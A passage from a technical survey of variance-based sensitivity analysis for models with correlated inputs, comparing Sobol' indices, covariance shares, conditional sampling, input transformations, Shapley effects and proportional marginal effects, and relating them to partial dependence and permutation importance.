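- f_12 = x1·x2 − 0.4·(x1² + x2²) + 0.3

Each input now has a term of its own, which it lacks when the inputs are independent with mean zero. These terms appear because x1 and x2 tend to be large together and with the same sign, so a large x1² predicts a large product.

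It was not obvious that such a decomposition exists for every joint law. In 2012 Gaëlle Chastaing, Fabrice Gamboa and Clémentine Prieur proved existence and uniqueness under a condition on the joint density. For every split of the inputs into two groups, the joint density must everywhere be at least some fixed positive fraction of the product of the two groups' densities. Grandjacques and colleagues describe the conditions as light, whereas Il Idrissi and colleagues, who later proved existence under weaker ones, call them significantly limiting. The stricter judgement seems fair, because even correlated normal inputs fail the condition. If x1 and x2 are positively correlated, the joint density at a very high x1 and a very low x2, divided by its value under independence, falls towards zero as the values grow more extreme. The condition is not necessary, however, as the solutions above show.

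### Structural and correlative shares

Once the terms may be correlated, their variances no longer add up to Var(Y). Genyuan Li, Herschel Rabitz and co-authors proposed in 2010 to count the covariances as well. The share of a group A is the covariance of its term with the output, which splits into two parts:

Cov(f_A, Y) / Var(Y) = Var(f_A) / Var(Y) + Σ Cov(f_A, f_B) / Var(Y)

where the sum runs over all other groups B. The first part is the structural contribution and the second is the correlative contribution. The shares always add up to 1, because the terms add up to f and the covariance of Y with itself is its variance. Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur built their indices on the same split, with hierarchically orthogonal terms.

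In the two-input sum, each input has a structural contribution of 1/3 and a correlative contribution of 1/6. The rule splits the unit of variance from their covariance equally between them. Both contributions of the unused input are zero, which is more useful than its first-order index of 0.25 to an auditor who wants to know which inputs f relies on.

The split depends on how the analyst constructs the terms. *Sensitivity analysis of high-dimensional models with correlated inputs* (Kardoš, Edeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that first decomposes an approximation of f as if the inputs were independent, then computes the covariances of the terms on dependent samples. This makes no difference for the two-input sum. For the product x1·x2 with a correlation of 0.5, it assigns all the variance to the pair, because the only term under independence is x1·x2. With hierarchically orthogonal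 terms, the pair's share is 0.36 and each input's share is 0.32 (0.256 structural and 0.064 correlative). The shares add up to 1 in both versions, so the total can't be used to choose between them.

A correlative contribution can also be negative, sometimes by enough to make the input's whole share negative. Suppose f = x1 + b·x2 and the inputs have a correlation of −0.5. The table gives the results for x2.

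| b | Structural | Correlative | Share | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | −0.12 | −0.07 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

When b is 0.2, x2 has a share of −7% and x1 has 107%. The term 0.2·x2 tends to move against x1, so the output variance is 0.84 with the term and 1 without it. A negative share means that the term reduces the output's variation under this joint law. Learning x2 still cannot make the output less certain on average, and here it removes 11% of the variance.

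The row for b = 0.5 is more troublesome in practice. The structural and correlative parts cancel, so the share is zero even though f uses x2 and a quarter of the variance remains after x1 is known. An analyst who reports only the sum of the two parts could mistake x2 for an unused input. Reporting the parts separately avoids that mistake but leaves two numbers for each input and no rule for ranking inputs by them. Kardoš and colleagues consider the interpretation of these contributions unclear.

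### Conditional sampling

In 2012, Sergei Kucherenko, Stefano Tarantola and Paola Annoni kept the original definitions of both indices and changed how they are estimated. The standard estimator swaps columns, which breaks the correlation in the mixed rows. For the two-input sum, with both tables drawn from the joint distribution, its estimates approach 0.5 for the first-order index and 1/3 for the total index as the number of runs grows. The correct values are 0.75 and 0.25. With independent inputs, both indices would be 0.5, so the pair of estimates does not match that case either.

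The remedy is to draw the replaced values from their conditional distribution. To estimate the first-order index of x1, the analyst

1. draws a complete set of inputs from the joint law and runs the model;
2. keeps x1 and draws new values of all the other inputs from their distribution given x1;
3. runs the model again and computes the covariance of the two outputs over many such pairs.

In the example, step 2 sets the new x2 to 0.5·x1 plus a normal error with variance 0.75. For the total index, the analyst keeps the other inputs, draws a new x1 given their values, and applies Jansen's formula as before. The two indices can no longer share a mixed run, so this plan takes n(2d + 1) runs instead of n(d + 2). Kardoš and colleagues note that the number of runs used for a linear model with only three inputs would be prohibitive for complex simulators, though they call that number conservative.

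The analyst must also know every conditional distribution, which is a harder requirement. Kucherenko and co-authors used a Gaussian copula, which maps each input to a normal variable and describes all the dependence through the correlations between those variables. Grandjacques and colleagues object that many joint distributions share the same single-input distributions and the same correlations, and that choosing the wrong one can lead to very different indices.

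Knowing each input's distribution and the correlation between inputs is not always enough to determine the sensitivity indices. Suppose x1 and x2 are both standard normal with correlation 0.5, and f = x1·x2. If the inputs are jointly normal, the first-order index of x1 is 0.40. If instead x2 equals x1 with probability 3/4 and −x1 with probability 1/4, both inputs are still standard normal and their correlation is still 0.5, but the index is 0.18.

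### Indices with and without dependence in a Bayesian network

Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli avoid sampling for models that are Bayesian networks, which are graphs of random variables whose arrows show which other variables each variable's probabilities depend on. The function f is the expected value of an output variable given the values of chosen input variables, and the network supplies the joint distribution of those inputs. Their algorithm rewrites the variances in both indices as sums over the network and computes them exactly.

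Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli tested their algorithm on an artificial network of 40 variables, 15 of them inputs. Each variable has three levels, so the inputs have about 14 million possible combinations. The output is the sum of three variables, each coded 0, 1 or 2. The algorithm took about 6 seconds to compute all the first-order indices and 11 seconds for the total indices. The researchers then removed the dependence between the inputs and repeated the calculation. The table shows four of the 15 inputs.

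| Input | First-order, independent | Total, independent | First-order, dependent | Total, dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.154 | 0.014 |
| E5 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.275 | 0.031 |
| E6 | 0.343 | 0.343 | 0.380 | 0.175 |
| E11 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.012 | 0.012 |

Without dependence, the 15 first-order indices add up to 0.997, so the model is very nearly a sum of one-input functions. With dependence, the first-order indices add up to 1.69 and the total indices to 0.48. The first-order index exceeds the total index for eleven inputs. For the other four, including E11, the two indices stay almost equal but fall by more than half. One would expect this if these four inputs depend only weakly on the rest and dependence among the others increases the output variance.

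Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli conclude that an analyst who assumed independence would overlook the relevance of E2 and E5. This is true for someone deciding which inputs to observe, since under dependence E5 rises from fourth place to second by first-order index. But it comes fifth by total index, and accounts for only 3% of the variance when the other inputs are known. The other inputs therefore provide much of the information that E5 gives about the output. The experiment shows how large the effect of dependence can be, but the network was designed to illustrate the method, so the result can't be used to estimate the effect's usual size.

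### Transforming the inputs to independence

Another group of repairs replaces the correlated inputs with independent ones and applies the classical theory unchanged. Mara and Tarantola developed this approach in *Variance-based sensitivity indices for models with dependent inputs* (2012) and extended it with Annoni in 2015. One tool for it is the Rosenblatt transformation, which takes the inputs in a chosen order. It keeps the information in the first input and replaces each later input with its position in its conditional distribution given the inputs before it. The new variables are independent, and together they determine the original inputs.

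For normal inputs the step is simple. With x1 first, the two-input example becomes

x1 = z1 and x2 = 0.5·z1 + 0.866·z2

where z1 and z2 are independent standard normal variables and 0.866 is the square root of 0.75. The variable z2 carries the part of x2 that x1 does not predict. The sum x1 + x2 turns into 1.5·z1 + 0.866·z2, so z1 accounts for 75% of the variance and z2 for 25%. With x2 first, the percentages change places. Each input therefore receives 0.75 when it comes first and 0.25 when it comes last, although neither f nor the joint law has changed. In the unused-input example, x2 receives nothing when it comes last and 0.25 when it comes first.

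The Nataf transformation instead maps each input to a normal variable and then removes the correlations with a linear step. It gives independent variables only if the Gaussian copula describes the dependence correctly, so the objection of Grandjacques and colleagues applies to it too.

Kardoš and colleagues call the index of an input placed first the full index, and it includes what the input shares with the others. The independent index is the index of an input placed last, and it excludes the shared part. Both have a first-order and a total version because the new variables can interact. The full first-order index equals the ordinary first-order index, and the independent total index equals the ordinary total index.

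In the two-input sum, the first-order index (0.75) can exceed the total index (0.25) because the two come from different orderings of the inputs. Within a single ordering, the new variables are independent, so a first-order index can never exceed the matching total index. Lamboni (2021), in *On dependent generalized sensitivity indices and asymptotic distributions*, cites this property as the advantage of Mara and Tarantola's method for ranking single inputs, and extends the approach to arbitrary groups of inputs.

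The price is that the results describe the new variables. Grandjacques and colleagues illustrate this with two inputs spread evenly over the triangle where x1 and x2 are at least 0 and x1 + x2 is at most 1. The correlation is −0.5 and the output is again x1 + x2. In the order that starts with x1, the second new variable is u2 = x2/(1 − x1), which is uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of x1. The output becomes

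x1 + (1 − x1)·u2

This formula contains a product, so a plain sum has acquired an interaction.

| Position of an input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Last | 2/3 | 3/4 |

The interaction accounts for 1/12 of the variance and comes entirely from the shape of the triangle. Grandjacques and colleagues see no obvious way to interpret it in terms of the original inputs.

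With d inputs there are d! possible orders, more than a trillion for the 15 inputs of the Bayesian network. Kardoš and colleagues point out that d orders are enough to compute all the full and independent indices, since rotating the list puts each input first once and last once. An input in a middle position gets credit only for the variance it explains beyond the earlier inputs, so its credit depends on which inputs those are. An input's Shapley effect, proposed in 2014, is the explained variance it adds, averaged over all orders.

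### Correlated parameters in a cooling model

Kardoš and colleagues applied a transformation of this kind to a cup of coffee that cools from 95 °C. The temperature after t minutes is

T(t) = T_env + (95 − T_env)·e^(−κt)

where T_env is the temperature of the surroundings and κ is the rate at which the cup loses heat. They gave T_env a mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 1.5, and κ a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.008, both normal. To keep the number of runs low, they approximated the model by polynomials in the independent variables. From the third degree upwards, the indices were within 0.05 of those from 8,000 quasi-Monte Carlo samples.

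When the parameters are independent, κ has more influence than T_env for the first 75 minutes, but by the end T_env explains nearly all the variance. Kardoš and colleagues then introduced a correlation of 0.4 between the two, reasoning that the cup's material might lose heat more readily in warmer surroundings, and ran the analysis in both orders.

By the end of the simulation, the coffee has reached the temperature of its surroundings whatever the value of κ, so κ has become an unused input. Its independent index is close to zero, but its full index approaches the squared correlation, 0.16. This full index rises towards 1 as the correlation does, while the independent index of T_env falls to zero. Kardoš and colleagues attribute the rise to the correlation with T_env and not to κ itself.

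Earlier in the cooling, the independent index of κ is larger than its full index. At 50 minutes, a linear approximation around the mean values gives κ an index of roughly 0.76 if the parameters are independent. With the correlation, its full index is about 0.70 and its independent index about 0.97. A high κ cools the coffee, but it tends to come with warmer surroundings, which partly offset the effect. κ alone therefore predicts the temperature less well than it would if the parameters were independent. Knowing T_env, however, leaves almost all of the uncertainty in the temperature, and that remainder is due to κ. So the full index is not an upper bound on the independent one, despite its name.

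Kardoš and colleagues also computed derivatives in the transformed variables. When the parameters are independent, the derivative of the temperature with respect to κ is always negative, but correlation makes it positive late in the simulation. They describe this as a reversal of the model's behaviour, which is misleading because f has not changed. The derivative becomes positive because cups with a higher κ tend to stand in warmer rooms and so tend to end up warmer. In the same room, a cup with a higher κ will still have colder coffee.

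## Sharing variance by Shapley's rule, from 2014

When an analyst transforms dependent inputs into independent ones, each input's credit depends on the arbitrary order in which the inputs are taken. Game theorists face the same problem with teams, where a member's contribution depends on who has already joined. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed averaging each member's contribution over all possible joining orders.

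### The rule and its axioms

A cooperative game has a set of players and a value function v, which assigns a number to every group of players and zero to the empty group. Suppose d players join one after another, and each receives the amount by which its arrival raises the value of the group. A player's Shapley value is the average of these amounts over all d! orders. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, write it as a sum over the groups A that do not contain player i:

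φ_i = (1/d) · Σ ( v(A ∪ {i}) − v(A) ) / C(d − 1, |A|)

C(d − 1, |A|) is the number of such groups of the same size as A. The formula therefore averages the player's gains over the groups of each size, then averages the d results.

Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies these four axioms:

- Efficiency: the players' amounts add up to the value of the full group.
- Symmetry: two players receive the same amount if each would add the same value to any group that contains neither of them.
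- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any group receives nothing.
- Additivity: if the value function is the sum of two others, each player receives the sum of its amounts in those two games.

### Explained variance as the value

In 2014 Owen proposed treating a model's inputs as the players. The value of a group is the share of output variance that it explains:

v(A) = Var(E[Y | x_A]) / Var(Y)

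Eunhye Song, Barry Nelson and Jeremy Staum recommended the measure for dependent inputs in 2016 and named the results Shapley effects. Statisticians had used the same averaging in linear regression since 1980, when Lindeman, Merenda and Gold divided R², the share of variance that a regression explains, among its predictors.

With independent inputs, the rule splits the variance of each term in Hoeffding's decomposition equally among the inputs in that term. For x1 + x2 + x1·x2 with x2 centred on 1, the first-order indices are 2/3 and 1/6 and the interaction index is 1/6. Each input receives half of the interaction, so the Shapley effects are 3/4 and 1/4. Under independence, an input's Shapley effect always lies between its first-order index, which excludes interactions, and its total index, which includes them in full.

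When the inputs are dependent, the terms are no longer uncorrelated, but averaging over orders still gives nonnegative shares that sum to 1. No share can be negative because learning one more input never lowers the explained variance. The shares sum to 1 because the gains in every order add up to the value of the full group, which is 1. The output must have finite variance, but the joint distribution may rule out some combinations of inputs. In an example from Owen and Prieur, a sea turtle's weight depends on whether it is male and whether it is carrying eggs, which cannot both be true.

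Owen and Prieur give two reasons for preferring Shapley effects to the shares built on hierarchical orthogonality. The stronger one is that an input f uses can have a negative share and so rank below an input f ignores, whose share is zero. They also say that the decomposition behind those shares is unavailable for correlated normal inputs, but it does exist for the two-input sum.

For two inputs there are only two orders. The table gives the gains for both running examples, in which the correlation is 0.5.

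| | Gain when learned first | Gain when learned last | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = x1 + x2, input x1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| f = x1 + x2, input x2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| f = x1, input x1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| f = x1, input x2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |

An input's first-order index is its gain when learned first, and its total index is its gain when learned last. With two inputs, the Shapley effect is therefore the average of the two indices. If the inputs have correlation ρ, the unused input's Shapley effect is ρ²/2, which is 0.405 at ρ = 0.9 and approaches 0.5 as ρ approaches 1.

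Song, Nelson and Staum also showed that the Shapley effects stay the same if the value of a group is its total index, the share of variance that remains when all the inputs outside the group are known. Adding an input to the group removes it from the known inputs, so its contribution in any order equals its contribution in the reverse order under the original definition of value. The average over all orders is therefore the same.

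### Comparisons with the Sobol' indices

Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, worked out how Shapley effects compare with the first-order and total indices in several small models. In their linear examples, the Shapley effect always lay between the two indices, a result they call the sandwich effect. Correlation also made the effects of the correlated inputs more similar. When x2 has twice the standard deviation of x1 and the output is their sum, the Shapley effect of x2 is 0.8 without correlation and about 0.53 at a correlation of 0.9, and it tends to 0.5 as the correlation approaches 1.

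The sandwich effect can fail with three inputs. Let f = x1 + x2·x3, where all inputs are standard normal, x2 is independent of the others, and x1 and x3 have a correlation of about 0.71, so that its square is 0.5. The output variance is 2. The share that x3 adds depends on which inputs are already known:

| Inputs known before x3 | Number of orders | Variance share added by x3 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 0.25 |
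| x1 | 1 | 0 |
| x2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| x1 and x2 | 2 | 0.25 |

The average over the six orders is about 0.29, which is higher than the first-order and total indices, both 0.25. Once x2 is known, learning x3 determines the product x2·x3 and also removes half the variance of x1. Neither index covers this case, because the first-order index is computed with no other input known and the total index with all the others known. Iooss and Prieur show that the Shapley effect of x3 exceeds both indices whenever the squared correlation is between 3/7 and 3/5.

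### Sampling the orders

An exact calculation needs the explained variance of every non-empty group, or 2^d − 1 quantities. That is 2,047 for 11 inputs and more than a million for 20. Song, Nelson and Staum proposed drawing orders at random instead. For each order, the analyst

1. adds the inputs one at a time to the set of known inputs;
2. draws one set of values for the known inputs and three completions from the conditional distribution of the rest;
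3. runs the model on the three completions and takes the variance of the outputs as an estimate of the variance that remains;
4. credits each input with the fall in this estimate when it joins.

Three runs give a very rough estimate, but the errors average out over many orderings of the inputs. However, the same runs don't give accurate Sobol' indices, and the method still requires the inputs' conditional distributions.

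Iooss and Prieur applied Shapley's rule to the ultrasonic inspection of a weld. The simulator computes the echo from a defect in the weld. Its 11 uncertain inputs are four elastic coefficients and the grain orientations in seven regions of the metal. An earlier study had treated all the inputs as independent, although the welding process makes neighbouring orientations depend on each other. Engineers estimated correlations as high as 0.96 between orientations.

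With 10,000 random orders, the calculation took about 310,000 runs. Using all 40 million orders, with the same three runs per step, would have taken about 1.2 billion. The schedule allowed only a few hundred runs of the real simulator, so Iooss and Prieur fitted a metamodel to 500 runs and applied the method to the metamodel. It explained 87% of the output's variance, compared with 25% for a linear model.

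Two orientations had Shapley effects above 20%, and a third had an effect of 11%. Five inputs had effects between 6% and 8%, and three elastic coefficients had effects below 3% each. Fixing these three coefficients at their means lowered the output variance by 5.3%, close to the sum of their effects (about 6%). Iooss and Prieur present this as support for using Shapley effects to choose which inputs to fix. But the three coefficients are independent of each other and of all other inputs, so the check does not test the method on correlated inputs.

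They also attribute the differences from the earlier ranking to the correlations. For example, one of the three coefficients had an effect above 9% in the earlier study. The correlations are a plausible cause, but the new study also changed the shapes of the input distributions, fitted a different metamodel and compared Shapley effects with normalised total indices.

### Credit for an input that f ignores

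The main objection to Shapley effects is that they can give a nonzero value to an input the model doesn't use, such as the 0.125 for x2 here. Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, call such an input exogenous and report that the phenomenon has become known as "Shapley's joke". They point out that an analyst who sees only the Shapley effects of a black box can't tell whether it uses x2.

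The null-player axiom doesn't prevent this, because x2 explains a quarter of the output variance on its own and so isn't a null player. The axiom applies to the value function, which here is explained variance, and that measures what an input reveals about the output, whether or not f uses the input.

Defenders of Shapley effects reply that this information deserves credit. Owen and Prieur consider the extreme case f = 10⁶·x1 + x2, where x1 = 10⁶·x2. The two inputs receive equal shares despite their different coefficients, which Owen and Prieur find reasonable because f can be written as a function of either input alone. Herin and colleagues accept that credit for correlation can be useful in factor prioritisation.

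The reply is convincing for exact copies but weaker for a correlation of 0.5, where x2 cannot replace x1. Measuring x2 removes 25% of the variance if x1 is unknown and none if x1 is known. The Shapley effect of 0.125 is the average of the two, so it does not give the reduction in either case. An analyst who knows which case applies should use the corresponding index.

An input with a small coefficient gets much the same Shapley effect as one with a zero coefficient. Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, consider f = x1 + x2 + 0.001·x3, where x2 is independent of the other two inputs and x3 has a correlation of 0.9 with x1. The Shapley effect of x3 is 0.2028.

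An essential input can also look negligible when its credit is divided among many correlated inputs. Cho and Joseph note that if p inputs are perfectly correlated, each has a Shapley effect of 1/p, however many of them f uses. Suppose f = x1 and the data contain 19 near-copies of x1. All 20 inputs then have effects of about 0.05, yet fixing x1 removes all the variation in the output. Iooss and Prieur's claim that an analyst can safely fix an input whose Shapley effect is close to zero can therefore fail when there are many inputs. It holds for two inputs, because a small average then means that both indices are small.

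### Proportional marginal effects

Herin and colleagues replaced Shapley's equal sharing with proportional sharing. Their proportional marginal effects (PME) adapt Barry Feldman's 2005 regression method, which he designed to give no credit to predictors with a zero coefficient.

The value of a group A is now its total index, written w(A). The PME is still an average of gains over orders, but the orders have unequal weights. The weight of an order is proportional to

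1 / ( w(first input) · w(first two inputs) · … · w(all inputs) )

An order gets a large weight if the groups at its beginning have small total indices. For two inputs, the formula reduces to

PME_1 = T_1 / (T_1 + T_2)

where T_1 and T_2 are the total indices. In the two-input sum both are 0.25, so each input receives 0.5. In the unused-input example they are 0.75 and 0, so x1 receives 1 and x2 receives 0. When a total index is zero, the weights involve a division by zero, so Herin and colleagues replace zeros by a small positive number and take the limit as it shrinks. In effect, all the weight goes to the order in which x2 is learned last, where it adds nothing.

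Unlike Shapley's rule, the proportional rule gives different results for explained variance and for total indices. In the unused-input example, with explained variance as the value, the proportional rule would give 1/1.25 = 0.8 to x1 and 0.2 to x2, which is more than the Shapley effect of x2.

Herin and colleagues prove that an input receives a share of zero if it belongs to the largest group of inputs that f can be computed without, and a positive share otherwise. The result assumes that no input is an exact function of the others. The next table compares the two measures for standard normal inputs.

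| Model | Correlation | Shapley effects of x1 and x2 | PME of x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.5 | 0.875 and 0.125 | 1 and 0 |
| x1 | 0.9 | 0.595 and 0.405 | 1 and 0 |
| x1 + 2·x2 | 0 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.20 and 0.80 |
| x1 + 2·x2 | 0.5 | 0.34 and 0.66 | 0.20 and 0.80 |
| x1 + 2·x2 | 0.9 | 0.47 and 0.53 | 0.20 and 0.80 |

In these models the PME depends only on the coefficients, because correlation reduces both total indices by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. In Cho and Joseph's example, the small coefficient of x3 also gives it a small share, with a PME of 5.0 × 10⁻⁷.

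The two rules also treat interactions differently. For f = x1 + x1·x2 with independent inputs, half the variance comes from x1 alone and half from the interaction. Shapley's rule splits the interaction equally, so x1 receives 3/4 of the variance and x2 receives 1/4. The total indices are 1 and 1/2, so the PME are 2/3 and 1/3, which gives x2 two thirds of the interaction. The weaker input therefore receives more under the PME than under Shapley's rule, although Herin and colleagues say that the PME tend to favour the inputs that are already most influential.

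The PME can also change abruptly when inputs are strongly correlated. In the unused-input example with a correlation of 0.99, the total index of x1 is only 0.02. The PME still assigns all the variance to x1, because of the 2% that x2 cannot predict. If x2 becomes an exact copy of x1, the PME jumps to 0.5 for each. An analyst working from estimated indices may be unable to tell these cases apart.

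Herin and colleagues added a correlated unused input to a standard test function, drew from its conditional distributions and obtained a PME of zero at every correlation. Getting zero is easy when the analyst can run f, because changing an unused input leaves the output exactly the same. They then studied a robot arm with four segments. The inputs are the segments' lengths L1 to L4 and angles A1 to A4, and the output is the distance from the shoulder to the end of the arm. For the arm, they had a fixed sample of 2,000 rows and used similar rows in place of conditional draws.

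| Input | Estimated Shapley effect | Estimated PME |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 35.4% | 48.0% |
| L2 | 18.2% | 12.1% |
| A2 | 10.2% | 14.9% |
| L3 | 9.0% | 4.2% |
| A3 | 8.4% | 8.0% |
| A4 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| A1 | 6.4% | 4.9% |
| L4 | 5.1% | 2.4% |

Herin and colleagues find it reassuring that no input has a PME of zero, because the formula for the distance contains all eight inputs, but one of them, A1, has no effect on the distance. The direction of each segment is the sum of all the angles up to it, so changing A1 only turns the whole arm about the shoulder. Its true PME is therefore zero, yet its estimate of 4.9% is higher than those for L3 and L4, which do affect the distance. So the theorem about unused inputs does not guarantee that estimates from a modest sample will identify them.

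Herin and colleagues also describe the PME ranking as more decisive, but a wider spread of shares doesn't make a ranking more accurate. They acknowledge that their tests are too limited for general conclusions.

The PME needs the same model runs as the Shapley effects if the analyst estimates the value of every group. Sampling random orders instead is harder for the PME, because the weight of an order depends on the total indices of the groups in it, and three runs per group are too few to estimate those. Cho and Joseph reduce the computation by first screening out inputs that appear unnecessary, then computing the PME for the q inputs left, which requires 2^q groups. The screening is designed for noisy data, where estimated total indices are rarely exactly zero. They prove that keeping a few unnecessary inputs does not change the true PME, provided that there is a single smallest set of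 inputs that predicts the output as well as all of them. This is not true of Shapley effects, where adding an unused but correlated input reduces the shares of the others.

### Two free choices

The disagreement between Shapley effects and PME is one example of a wider freedom in how to divide the output variance. *On the coalitional decomposition of parameters of interest* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) shows that a quantity such as this variance has infinitely many decompositions into parts for groups of inputs. The analyst can choose almost any value function that assigns the whole quantity to the full group. Inclusion-exclusion then produces parts that add up correctly, whatever the joint law, so a correct total is weak evidence that the parts mean anything. In one trivial case, the value function assigns the full variance to every group, including the empty one, and the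 decomposition gives all of the variance to the empty group.

Explained variance at least ties each group's value to the inputs in it. But its parts are guaranteed to be non-negative only when the inputs are independent, and in the two-input sum the pair's part is −0.5. Shapley's rule splits this negative part equally between the inputs, giving each a total of 0.5, which hides their overlap.

The analyst also has to choose how to share the parts. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) describes two large families of sharing rules, both of which always distribute the full amount. A rule in the Weber set averages the gains over orders, which can have any probabilities. Shapley's rule makes all orders equally likely, while other rules can give more weight to orders that fit prior knowledge about causes. A rule in the Harsanyi set divides each group's part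 among its members in any proportions, and Shapley's rule divides it equally.

Il Idrissi and colleagues argue mainly that Shapley's axioms constrain the sharing rule but not the value function. The uniqueness theorem therefore identifies one rule for a game the analyst has already chosen, and cannot show that explained variance was the right quantity to share. They recommend choosing the quantity to explain first, then a value function suited to it, and only then a sharing rule. They regard the value function as the most important choice and efficiency as the only essential axiom. The same point applies to Shapley values for single predictions, where the value function also determines whether the calculation uses the joint law or the product law.

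A calculation with two small models shows how much the results depend on each choice. The inputs have a correlation of −0.5 in f = x1 + 0.2·x2 and 0.5 in the unused-input example. In the first row of the table, the value of a group is the variance of the terms that belong to it, a value function that Owen and Prieur mention for sums.

| Value function | Sharing rule | Share of x2 in x1 + 0.2·x2 | Share of unused x2 |
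|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the group's own terms | Shapley | −0.07 | 0 |
| Explained variance | Shapley | 0.07 | 0.125 |
| Explained variance | proportional | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Total index | proportional | 0.04 | 0 |

In every row, the shares of x1 and x2 add up to 1. The first two rows use the same sharing rule, so the credit for the unused input comes from using explained variance as the value, not from Shapley's axioms. This supports Il Idrissi and colleagues' emphasis on the value function. But the sharing rule also matters. If the value is the total index, Shapley's rule still gives the unused input 0.125, while the proportional rule gives it zero.

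The shares in the first row are the covariance shares of Li, Rabitz and co-authors. To use this value function, the analyst must know the terms of f. These terms are obvious in x1 + 0.2·x2, but for a black box the analyst must first choose a decomposition.

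## Sensitivity measures applied to trained models, from 2001

Machine learning practitioners usually use partial dependence, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001 to plot how a trained model's output varies with one or two of its features. That year Leo Breiman also proposed permutation importance, which scores a feature by how much shuffling its column increases the model's error. Scholbeck and colleagues point out that machine learning researchers worked largely apart from sensitivity analysis and rebuilt several of its tools. When the inputs are independent, partial dependence and permutation importance both recover quantities from Hoeffding's decomposition.

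### Partial dependence

The partial dependence of f on x1 is the average output when the analyst sets x1 to a chosen value and lets the other inputs vary as they do in the data:

PD_1(x1) = E[ f(x1, x_−1) ]

The average is over x_−1, drawn without regard to the value of x1. To estimate it, the analyst writes the chosen value into the x1 column of every row, runs the model on all the rows and averages the outputs. Repeating this for a range of values gives a curve. With 1,000 rows and 20 values, the curve takes 20,000 model runs.

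If the inputs are independent, fixing x1 does not change the distribution of the others, so the partial dependence is the conditional expectation E[Y | x1]. Subtracting the mean output gives Hoeffding's term f_1. The variance of the partial dependence curve divided by the output variance is the first-order index. For f = x1 + x2 + x1·x2 with independent standard normal inputs, the curve is the line x1, whose variance of 1 is a third of the output variance. To get the pair term, the analyst averages with two inputs fixed, subtracts the two single-input curves, and adds back the mean.

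The curves differ when the inputs are dependent. The next table compares three of them for standard normal inputs with a correlation of 0.5. Each curve includes the mean output, and the last column uses the hierarchically orthogonal terms.

| Model and input | Partial dependence | Conditional expectation | Orthogonal term plus mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2, input x1 | x1 | 1.5·x1 | x1 |
| x1, unused input x2 | 0 | 0.5·x2 | 0 |
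| x1·x2, input x1 | 0 | 0.5·x1² | 0.1 + 0.4·x1² |

In the first two rows, partial dependence matches the formula of f, which suits an auditor. In the third row, the curve for x1 is flat even though f uses x1, because the upward slopes at positive x2 cancel the downward slopes at negative x2. A flat curve therefore does not show that the model ignores an input.

### Permutation importance and the total index

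Permutation importance involves the target as well as the model. Let Z be the target and suppose that f is the correct regression function, E[Z | x]. Then Z = f(x) + e, where the noise e averages to zero whatever the inputs are. Let x^(i) be the inputs after the analyst has replaced x_i with its value from another row. Under squared loss, the permutation importance is the increase in the mean squared error:

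PI_i = E[ (Z − f(x^(i)))² ] − E[ (Z − f(x))² ]

The link to the total index takes four steps.

1. Before the shuffle the error is e, so the second expectation is E[e²].
2. After the shuffle the error is e + f(x) − f(x^(i)). Its mean square is E[e²] + 2·E[ e·(f(x) − f(x^(i))) ] + E[ (f(x) − f(x^(i)))² ].
3. The middle part is zero, because e averages to zero given the inputs and the new value of x_i comes from an unrelated row. This leaves PI_i = E[ (f(x) − f(x^(i)))² ].
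4. If the inputs are independent, x and x^(i) are two typical sets of inputs that agree in everything except x_i. By Jansen's formula, half their mean squared difference in output is the numerator of the total index.

Therefore

PI_i = 2 · Var(Y) · T_i

In the example above, the output variance is 3 and each total index is 2/3, so each input has a permutation importance of 4.

Only the last step requires independence. For the two-input sum with a correlation of 0.5, the permutation importance of each input is 2, whereas the formula would give 1.5. Some of the shuffled rows also combine values that rarely occur together under the joint distribution.

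Step 3 requires f to be correct, and no trained model is exactly correct. Suppose a learning algorithm fits noise and returns f = x1, although the target is unrelated to x1. The total index of x1 is 1, because f depends only on x1. The permutation importance of x1 is 0, because shuffling x1 does not make the predictions worse. The total index is the right measure for an auditor of the model, while permutation importance is right for a scientist who wants to know whether x1 helps predict the target.

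### Interpretation as a form of sensitivity analysis

Scholbeck and colleagues argue from such correspondences that interpreting trained models is sensitivity analysis under another name. They describe machine learning as a chain of functions. A tuning procedure chooses hyperparameters (settings such as the number of layers in a network), a learning algorithm turns the data and these settings into f, and an explanation method turns f and some data into a score or a plot. An analyst can study how sensitive any of these functions is to its inputs. Partial dependence shows how the prediction responds to the inputs of f, and permutation importance measures the effect on the prediction error. In 2014 Frank Hutter and co-authors used functional ANOVA to study how the error depends on the hyperparameters. An analyst could also ask how much a partial dependence curve changes when it is computed from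 a different subset of the data.

The argument is convincing for methods with an exact counterpart. It is less convincing for counterfactual explanations, which Scholbeck and colleagues also include. These search for the smallest change in someone's features that would alter a decision, which does not require a distribution of inputs or divide up any quantity. The definition also covers the splits of a decision tree and the coefficients of a regression, so it gives little guidance on which method to use. Their points about working habits are more useful. Engineers usually screen the inputs with a method that needs little computation before calculating variance-based indices, which need more, and they choose indices to suit named purposes, such as factor fixing.

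Scholbeck and colleagues also name dependent features as the main obstacle to borrowing methods. An engineer can usually run a simulator at any combination of inputs within their ranges, but a model trained on dependent features may have had almost no training data in large regions of the input space.

### Sobol' indices for regions of an image

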